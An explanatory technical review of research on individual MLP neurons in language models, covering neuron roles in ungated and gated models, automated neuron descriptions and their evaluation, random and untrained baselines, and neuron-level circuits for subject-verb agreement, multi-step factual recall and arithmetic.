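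More than 80 percent of the token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens they detect. One, for example, fires on "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather". This makes sense because the residual stream starts with the current token and has to end with a prediction of the next one. Before this finding, researchers had mostly assumed that later additions outweighed the current token. Some neurons also fired on sequences of two or three tokens (n-grams).

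OPT models, like GPT-2, also have positional neurons, which respond to a token's position in the text. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten of these neurons each respond to different positions and together cover all of them. Larger OPT models have fewer neurons that track exact position. Voita and colleagues see positional neurons as an exception to the key-value account, because they do not match any pattern in the text and their output vectors do not seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens.

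The number of dead neurons depends heavily on the activation function. *Stochastic activations* (2025) trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different activation functions. With ReLU, 94.8 percent of activations were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002 percent with SiLU (also called Swish). By Voita and colleagues' definition, a SwiGLU model would therefore have essentially no dead neurons. One could still look for neurons whose activations are always close to zero, but the result would depend on the threshold.

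ReLU doesn't fully explain the dead neurons, because the 350M OPT model also uses ReLU but has none. Unlike the other OPT models, it applies normalisation after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) also presents evidence from small models that neurons die mainly because of how training unfolds, rather than by chance.

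### Comparing a gated neuron's inputs with its output

A token detector that suppresses its own trigger is one example of a relationship between what a neuron reads and what it writes. Gerstner and Schütze studied this relationship in 12 gated models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using only the weights. For each neuron, they measured the cosine similarity between its output vector $v_i$ and the two vectors that determine when it fires, the gate vector $g_i$ and the second input vector $u_i$. They counted a similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as clearly different from zero, which gives six classes:

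| Similarity of $u_i$ and $v_i$ | $g_i$ also parallel to $v_i$ | $g_i$ not parallel to $v_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Negative | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Near zero | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction that it detects in the residual stream, and a depletion neuron weakens it. The conditional versions do this only when the gate also detects something else. A proportional-change neuron writes along its gate direction, by an amount that depends on $u_i$. An orthogonal-output neuron writes something unlike either of its inputs.

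In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25 percent of neurons wrote along a direction that they read, and up to 50 percent did so in some early-middle layers. Two random vectors in a space with 3,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this overlap cannot be chance. The great majority of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models had mostly enrichment in the early-middle layers and shifted towards depletion in the final layers.

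In the older models, by contrast, these neurons are in earlier layers. GPT-2's neurons with opposite input and output vectors are mostly in the early layers, and so are the OPT neurons that suppress their own triggers. Findings about which layers of GPT-2 contain neurons with a given role may therefore not hold for gated models.

Although $g_i$ and $u_i$ are usually nearly perpendicular, they often represent the same concept, because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads only (1, 0) fires positively on half of all directions in the plane. A neuron whose gate reads (1, 0) and whose second input reads (0, 1) fires strongly and positively on only a quarter of them. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking", and it could help a gated neuron detect a concept more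 precisely than a GELU neuron can.

They also found that the small negative values of Swish, which researchers often ignore, can have a function. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B usually removes "again" from the residual stream. When "again" is a plausible next word, the gate term can be slightly negative, which reverses the sign of the activation and makes the neuron promote "again" instead. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) also studies gated models, and locates the neurons responsible when one layer's output partly cancels an adjacent layer's.

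Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add related concepts, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that depletion neurons remove information that is no longer useful. But they did not ablate the neurons, and they chose their detailed examples, all from the last few layers, for being easy to interpret. The classes are well established as a description of the weights, but their function in the model is still mostly conjecture.

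### Which roles extend to gated models

| Role | Older, ungated models | Gated models |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and suppression | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | Weights and firing examined in OLMo-7B |
| Partition | GPT-2 | Not established |
| Entropy | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | Confirmed by ablation in Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, less clear in Llama-3-8B |
| Token frequency | GPT-2, Pythia | Not established |
| Switching off attention heads | GPT-2 | Heads behave similarly, but the neurons are untested |
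| Dead | OPT | Almost none with exactly zero activation |
| Suppressing the detected token | OPT | Early-middle layers mostly do the opposite |
| Position | OPT, GPT-2 | Not established |

Among these neurons, the evidence for a general feature of transformers is strongest for entropy neurons, because researchers have intervened on them in models with and without gated MLPs and traced the effect to the same mechanism. However, the gated models tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

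## Describing neurons in words and testing the descriptions

A neuron's weights show what it adds to the output but rarely what makes it fire, so researchers usually inspect the passages that activate it most strongly. Doing this by hand for hundreds of thousands of neurons is too slow, so since 2023 researchers have had language models write descriptions of neurons. These descriptions have improved a lot, but their quality scores are easy to misread.

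### One unit with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading top passages can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found the sentences in each of several datasets that most activated unit 221 of BERT's final layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events. Those from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have written a confident description that failed on the other two.

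To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a unit, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, and some contained random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
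|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they changed with the dataset. Each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets.

This happens partly because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Whatever direction a researcher picks, the top sentences from each dataset, such as Quora or Wikipedia, will come from one edge of that dataset's region. These sentences are often neighbours, so they resemble each other even if the direction has no particular meaning. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 in 25.

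The units did have some meaning. Within a single dataset, about a quarter of unit-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more common or steadily less common as the unit's activation rose, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9 percent of pairs, also far above chance.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer. The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, so it is less surprising that these units and random directions did equally well. The warning about top passages also applies to MLP neurons. One in Pythia had top passages that were mostly German words, although it responded to many other word combinations.

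### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the testing of descriptions. They applied three steps to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. **Explain.** Give GPT-4 some of the passages that activate a neuron most, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
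2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the description and some other text, without the real activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mix of random passages and the passages that activated the neuron most strongly.

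The descriptions scored poorly, averaging 0.151 according to later work by the research organisation Transluce. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, which is well under 1 percent of the total. It also said that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*.

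Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search had optimised them for this score, which weakens the result as evidence against treating neurons as units. A direction that is easy to describe may also have no special role in the model.

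Correlation measures whether a description predicts firing. To measure whether it predicts the part of the firing that matters to the model, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and looked at the change in the model's output:

$$\text{ablation score}=1-\frac{D(\text{simulated activations})}{D(\text{average activation})}$$

Here $D$ is the average difference between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the replacement. If mean ablation changes the predictions by 0.010 and the simulated activations change them by only 0.004, the score is 0.6. This score takes much more compute than correlation, which Bills and colleagues found to be a reasonable substitute and used for most of their results.

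Even a perfect ablation score would not explain what the neuron does for the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or count sentences, and a description of when it fires fits both.

### How confident descriptions failed

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. To test the second, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit.

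The neurons fired on only 64 percent of the strings that fit their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the strings they fired on fit the descriptions. The average F1 score was 0.56. One neuron, which GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

The original score missed such errors because the negative examples were too easy. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five top passages, which would all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages reveals the mistake is about 0.5 percent. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

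Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between their F1 scores and the original scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 300 descriptions had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is usually low. Their test was also harsh in counting any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong one.

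Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that affect the model's behaviour. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a group of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, and used the descriptions' scores to choose which neurons to change.

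Except on numbers, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by how well their activations tracked the relevant words had far larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of these accounted for 80 percent of the layer's effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for the tasks, but the descriptions did not identify them. These were groups of hundreds of neurons, though, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

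Some of the descriptions were too vague to test properly. More than 30 percent contained the phrase "related to". One described a neuron as responding to sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. These faults are serious, but they came from a 2023 method that asked for one short answer from a fixed set of passages, so they do not show that a better method would fail on the same neurons.

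### Better descriptions for Llama's neurons

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2024) describes all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the model has gated MLPs, the paper describes each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron activates positively on text about the eastern side of a region, such as east-coast breweries, and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

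Choi and colleagues' main improvement was to generate many descriptions and keep the best. For each pole, a language model wrote 25 candidates from varying selections of top passages, and a simulator scored them on other passages. Scores for the same neuron could vary widely. For one neuron, "mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08, "tokens with specific capitalized letters" scored 0.28, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. They had also finetuned the model that wrote the candidates on earlier top-scoring descriptions, so it produced good ones more often.

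The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the model. EleutherAI estimated an even steeper drop in the cost of describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder units in GPT-2, from about $200,000 with earlier methods to about $1,300 with Llama 3.1.

To judge the quality of the automated descriptions, Choi and colleagues had a human expert describe 100 randomly chosen poles. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each and could revise a description after seeing its score. On new passages, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 poles. Choi and colleagues compared the scores of the two sets instead of treating the human descriptions as correct answers, which is the better choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that measuring similarity to a "correct" description is unreliable,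 because many neurons have no single correct description.

The figure of 0.61 depends heavily on the simulator, which Choi and colleagues finetuned on descriptions and activations from the same model. When they scored the same descriptions using a larger Llama model without this training, the automated ones scored 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. A weak simulator may fail to apply a good description. Choi and colleagues also list as a limitation that a finetuned simulator may learn to associate certain phrases with certain activations even where a human reader would not.

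The advantage over the human expert shrinks but remains when the simulator is changed. The two projects used different models, texts and simulators, so the figures 0.61 and 0.151 do not show that descriptions became four times as good between 2023 and 2024.

The choice of passages also raises the score. Choi and colleagues used the 20 passages that activated the neuron most and five random ones. A description can score well on these passages by separating the two groups, without predicting how activations vary within either group. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 or 10, with no clear pattern, on every token of the 20 top passages, and 0 on every token of the other five. A simulator that predicts 9 throughout the top passages and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.97.

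*Explainer autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats*, a forum summary of work on learned features, reports that activations along some directions in the residual stream stayed high throughout a passage, and that GPT-4's descriptions could identify the right passages but not the variation within them. Identifying the right passage helps less for MLP neurons that fire on only one or two words per passage, because the simulator has to find the right words.

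### Predicting, simulating and triggering a neuron

The strongest results so far come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the interpretability company Goodfire. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated MLPs. They had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, instead of writing the description from a fixed set of passages. They then tested the descriptions in several ways.

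In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is much better than one would expect from the 2023 descriptions, but random text is an easy alternative, for the same reason as in the example of the two years.

Suppose a neuron fires only on passages about pancakes, which make up 100 of a million passages, and its description is "food". In a test, a judge uses the description to predict whether the neuron fires on each of those 100 passages and 100 random ones, four of which mention food. The judge gets all the pancake passages and 96 of the random ones right, so its accuracy is 98 percent. Over the whole million, the description would pick out about 40,000 passages, and the neuron would fire on only 0.25 percent of them. If the random passages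 were replaced with passages about other foods, the judge would do no better than guessing. A detection score against random text therefore shows that a description has the right general subject, but not whether it is specific enough. Similarly, users of Transluce's tool found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score that put more weight on precision.

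The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the description must predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token, at least where this affects the output. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predictions repaired 73 percent of the damage that they could have repaired. The test resembles the ablation score from 2023.

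The percentage is relative to a ceiling, the amount of damage that can be repaired, so it can be higher than the share of the total damage repaired. In an invented example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and only 0.08 of this is restorable, recovering 73 percent of the restorable part repairs 0.058, or 58 percent of the total. The figure also applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues concentrated on roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of each neuron's range, where they found it had most of its influence on the rest of the model.

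This restriction is reasonable because when Choi and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations on each run of the model, its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. But an average over ordinary text can hide exceptions. They sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations well below the neuron's maximum, which their descriptions might not cover. Someone investigating an unusual behaviour should therefore check how strongly the relevant neurons fire before relying on their descriptions.

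The third test was to write new text from the description. This text could make neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The result answers OpenAI's 2023 concern that a description might capture a correlation in the test data and fail on unusual text. It also reduces the problem of shifting datasets, since a description that fitted only one corpus would be little help in writing text outside it. But the test checks only whether text that fits the description activates the neuron, not whether the description covers everything that does. A neuron that fires on both tornadoes and Colorado could pass with a description that mentions only Colorado.

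Together, these tests are much stronger evidence than the correlations from 2023. They show that current methods can often describe what drives a neuron's strongest activations in enough detail to reproduce most of their effect. They provide less evidence about whether a neuron fires on everything that fits its description and on nothing else, which Huang and colleagues tested. It would be useful to run their test on the new descriptions.

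### Random directions and untrained networks

A high score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The most natural one is the score for random directions, which are random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. If these are just as easy to describe, good descriptions are no reason to prefer neurons as the unit of analysis.

Older evidence suggests that neurons are not especially interpretable. Random directions in BERT's output were as interpretable as single units, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of image models in which neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of them. In *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a forum post that used the 2023 scoring method, learned features scored higher than both neurons and random directions.

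None of this settles whether the MLP neurons of current language models are easier to describe than mixtures of neurons. The BERT result concerns a space without a privileged basis, and the 2013 study concerns images. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions when they analysed the circuits that neurons belong to. But their 95 percent figure compares passages that activate a neuron with random passages, so on its own it cannot show that neurons are easier to describe than mixtures. The best indirect evidence that they are comes from other methods. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons in early layers predicted word combinations better than random mixtures did.

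The other important comparison is with an untrained network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many regions that some were bound to match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have a similar problem, because they produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

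One of its experiments trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But the researchers also trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and at no layer were the real model's results statistically distinguishable from those of the copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The words of a sentence carry a lot of information about its sentiment and grammar, and some of this information remains after random layers process the sentence.

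The paper did not test descriptions of neurons, but there is direct evidence that description scores have this weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on trained and random transformers and found that automated descriptions of the SAE units scored similarly for both. This weakens earlier comparisons between kinds of unit, such as the finding in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) that SAE units were much more interpretable than neurons. An accurate description of an SAE unit may reflect structure in the text, or the SAE's own training, as much as anything the model has learned.

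The same could be true of neurons. In an untrained network, a neuron's random weights may make it respond most to the word "weather". The description "fires on the word 'weather'" would then be correct and could score well, even though training has given the neuron no function. This is less of a concern for a description such as "text about medical side effects, in any language", because random weights are unlikely to produce a neuron that fits it.

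*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple test. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the model and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of randomised versions that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If a trained model beats all 20 randomised versions of itself, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The randomised versions can be untrained networks, or the trained network with its activations randomly rotated. If neuron descriptions were tested this way, beating the untrained networks would show that the descriptions capture something the model learned. Beating the rotated activations would show that neurons are better units of description than arbitrary directions in the same layer.

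## Tracing circuits made of neurons

A prediction usually depends on many neurons in different layers, so a description of one neuron is usually not enough to explain it. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a small part of the model that accounts for most of its performance on a particular task. The nodes of a circuit can be attention heads, whole MLP layers, SAE units or single neurons, and its edges represent the influence of one node on another.

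For several years, circuits of neurons seemed far too large to be useful, which was one reason researchers preferred SAE units. Later results suggest that the circuits seemed so large mainly because of how researchers had measured the neurons.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, researchers first choose a score for the behaviour they want to explain. In a grammar task, this might be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one. They then mean-ablate every node outside the circuit and check how much of the score remains:

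$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ is the score after ablating every node, and $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit intact. If these scores are 5, 1 and 4.6, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ keeps what the model would score without any of the nodes from counting toward the circuit's faithfulness.

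To measure completeness, researchers use the same formula but ablate the circuit and keep everything else. If the score then falls to 1.2, the completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Despite the name, a low value is better, because it means the rest of the model cannot do the task alone. If a model had two separate mechanisms for a task, a circuit containing only one could have a faithfulness near 1 and still score badly on completeness.

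Both measures depend on what counts as a node. If the nodes are MLP neurons, the attention layers keep running during the test, so even a faithful circuit of neurons does not explain the whole computation.

### Why neurons looked inefficient

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with SAE units on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the nearest noun is not always the subject. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few SAE nodes destroyed the model's ability to do the task, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

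Marks and colleagues let their SAE circuits include "error nodes" because an SAE does not reconstruct activations perfectly. Each error node contains everything that the SAE missed at one place in the model. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged performance. They acknowledged that an error node is too large a unit to compare fairly with a neuron.

The more important problem was that Marks and colleagues used "neurons" to mean coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of attention and MLP layers, not hidden units.

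Each hidden unit's output vector is usually spread over nearly all of these coordinates, and an MLP layer's output in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them. If only one hidden unit in a layer contributed to the behavior being traced, a circuit of hidden units would need one node there, but a circuit of output coordinates might need thousands to pass on that unit's output vector.

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B with both kinds of unit. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates. Most of the apparent advantage of SAE units disappeared, although their circuits still needed somewhat fewer nodes than circuits of neurons.

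### How RelP assigns credit

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by choosing nodes with relevance patching (RelP) instead of integrated gradients, which the earlier study had used. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed the method for larger components at about the same time. Both groups built on a technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs.

RelP starts from a pair of prompts, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by a modified gradient:

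$$\mathrm{RelP}_i=(a_i-a_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Without the modification, this is attribution patching, a fast but often inaccurate estimate of what would happen if researchers replaced $a_i$ with $a_i'$. RelP computes the gradient as if each nonlinear operation were simpler than it is:

| Operation | What it does | Change to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the residual stream by a measure of its size | Treat the divisor as a constant |
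| Swish or GELU | Multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Treat the factor as a constant |
| Attention | Adds up vectors from earlier tokens, weighted by attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Multiplication in a gated MLP | Multiplies the gate by a second term | Halve the gradient |

Multiplication by a weight matrix is already linear, so it needs no change in the version that Arora and colleagues used.

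The rule for Swish avoids a problem similar to the one that integrated gradients was designed to solve. Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28 at an input of about −1.28, where its slope is zero. Input times gradient is therefore zero there, although the output is not. The rule holds constant the factor that multiplies the input, which is 0.218 at that point. The slope is then 0.218, and −1.28 × 0.218 gives the correct output of −0.28.

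The rule for gated MLPs prevents double counting by halving the credit for each of the two multiplied terms. If the gate is 3 and the second term is 2, their product is 6. The gradient with respect to the gate is 2, so the gate's credit is 3 × 2 = 6. The second term's credit is also 2 × 3 = 6, which makes 12 in total. Halving both credits brings the total back to 6. Without this rule, the credit for a path through ten gated layers would be about 1,000 times too large.

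With these rules, the credit reaching each layer adds up to the same total, apart from constant bias terms. Integrated gradients has a similar property, but Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes to compute it, while RelP needs only one.

These simplifications may also cause RelP to leave some neurons out of a circuit. Because it treats attention weights as constants, it gives a neuron no credit for changing which tokens an attention head attends to, which is how some neurons switch off heads. It also treats the divisor as a constant, so it misses the main effect of entropy neurons, which work by changing that divisor.

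RelP's estimates can be much better than those of attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. In GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores for whole MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects of replacing those outputs, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. However, on a benchmark that uses attention heads and whole MLP layers in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that RelP had the same average error as a version of attribution patching.

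Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model, so a poor estimate can lead to a larger circuit than necessary but cannot let a bad circuit pass the test.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B, roughly the same as the number of SAE units needed. Arora and colleagues selected the neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each sentence type and tested them on 40 others. Neurons also did well without paired sentences, which matters because most real text has no obvious counterpart. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, circuits made of neurons were again much smaller than those made of output coordinates and close in size to those made of SAE units.

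The drop from 1,500 neurons to 200 is partly due to the studies using different models. Comparing hidden units with output coordinates within Llama provides better evidence, because the model and task are the same.

Many neurons in these circuits respond to relevant features. In a larger, 500-node circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, middle-layer neurons at the subject mostly track whether the noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the final layers and relate to the form of the verb. Some automated descriptions were little help. The one for the layer-17 neuron's plural response began "words indicating qualities or categories".

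The connections are much less compact than the list of neurons. Arora and colleagues kept only the strongest edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They still needed around 100,000 edges, far too many for a person to read as a diagram, to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An earlier Anthropic study traced these steps in one of the company's models, using units from a learned replacement for the MLP layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

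RelP returned 257 neurons for this question. The researchers read the neurons' descriptions, picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

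This is good evidence that the groups have different functions, but it is less clear that they are the natural parts of the computation. The researchers knew the six categories from the earlier study, chose neurons whose descriptions fitted them, and selected a factor for each group. The other 234 neurons are not in the diagram. The researchers had also removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset.

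A test of one layer-23 neuron across all 50 questions in the dataset is more convincing. The neuron matters most when its activation is negative, and the description of its negative activations is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Rescaling its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. The model apparently still identified the state but did not get from there to its capital.

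### Arithmetic by many simple rules

Arithmetic is a useful test case for studying neuron circuits because researchers can check a neuron's behaviour on every combination of inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first found a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers with an average faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers starting about halfway through the model produce the answer.

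Keeping about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 percent) in each of those MLP layers was enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one input, such as whether it is even.

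Several rules together can identify the answer even though no single rule does. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers from 130 to 165, and a third does so for numbers ending in 8. The number 158 gains 3, and no other number gains more than 2.

Nikankin and colleagues compiled a list of heuristics by looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that it reflects what people can recognise. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. A match required an overlap of more than 0.6 between the prompts that activated the neuron and those that fitted the heuristic.

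They therefore also tested the heuristics by ablation. Zeroing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other prompts. Accuracy fell further when the neurons were chosen for each prompt from the heuristics that applied to it. Zeroing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply lowered it much less.

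The model's mistakes fit this account only loosely. Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristic neurons than those it got right, but together those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer. The title's claim that the model has no algorithm may depend on how numbers are split into tokens, since Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as one token and so cannot easily add digit by digit as people do.

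### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly system in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of 12 months.

Copying part of the residual stream from the question about months to an ordinary addition prompt usually made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. This method also revealed the correct sum for 63 percent of the month questions that the model got wrong, so many of the mistakes came from converting the sum to a month.

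The addition takes place in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues identified the directions in the residual stream that carry the result, then selected the 28 neurons whose output vectors lay most closely along them. These are 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent under two ablations, for questions about months, weekdays and hours that span at most one full cycle:

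| Task | No ablation | Zeroing the 28 neurons | Zeroing all other neurons in the layer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to accuracy on these tasks. But both tests left the other layers intact, and accuracy without the 28 neurons was still well above chance, so the rest of the model can sometimes produce the right answer without them.

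The neurons fall into clusters that fire periodically as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster represents the sum as an angle in its own plane. For a period $T$ and a sum $n$, the cluster's combined output points at an angle of about

$$\theta=360^\circ\times\frac{n}{T}$$

In the cluster with period 10, a sum of 22 has an angle of 792°, which is equivalent to 72°. The sums 2, 12 and 32 have the same direction, so this cluster gives only the last digit. The cluster with period 50 separates those sums, placing 22 at about 158° and 12 at about 86°.

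The longest period alone could in principle distinguish all the sums up to 100, but neighbouring sums would be less than 4° apart. The shorter periods put neighbouring sums further apart, which makes the correct answer easier to distinguish. Two neurons form the cluster with period 2, which separates odd sums from even ones. Zeroing these two neurons shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

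About 17 of the 28 neurons also use the multiplication in the gated MLP to combine the two inputs. In questions about hours, for example, one neuron's gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second term is active when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The product is large only when both conditions hold. In plain addition, by contrast, both terms respond to both numbers.

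The clusters are compatible with the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe. A neuron that fires on every sum ending in 2 looks like a separate rule when studied alone, but it may be part of a cluster that represents the last digit. Feucht and colleagues explain only one operation in one layer, so it is less clear how much of the model's arithmetic is organized this way.

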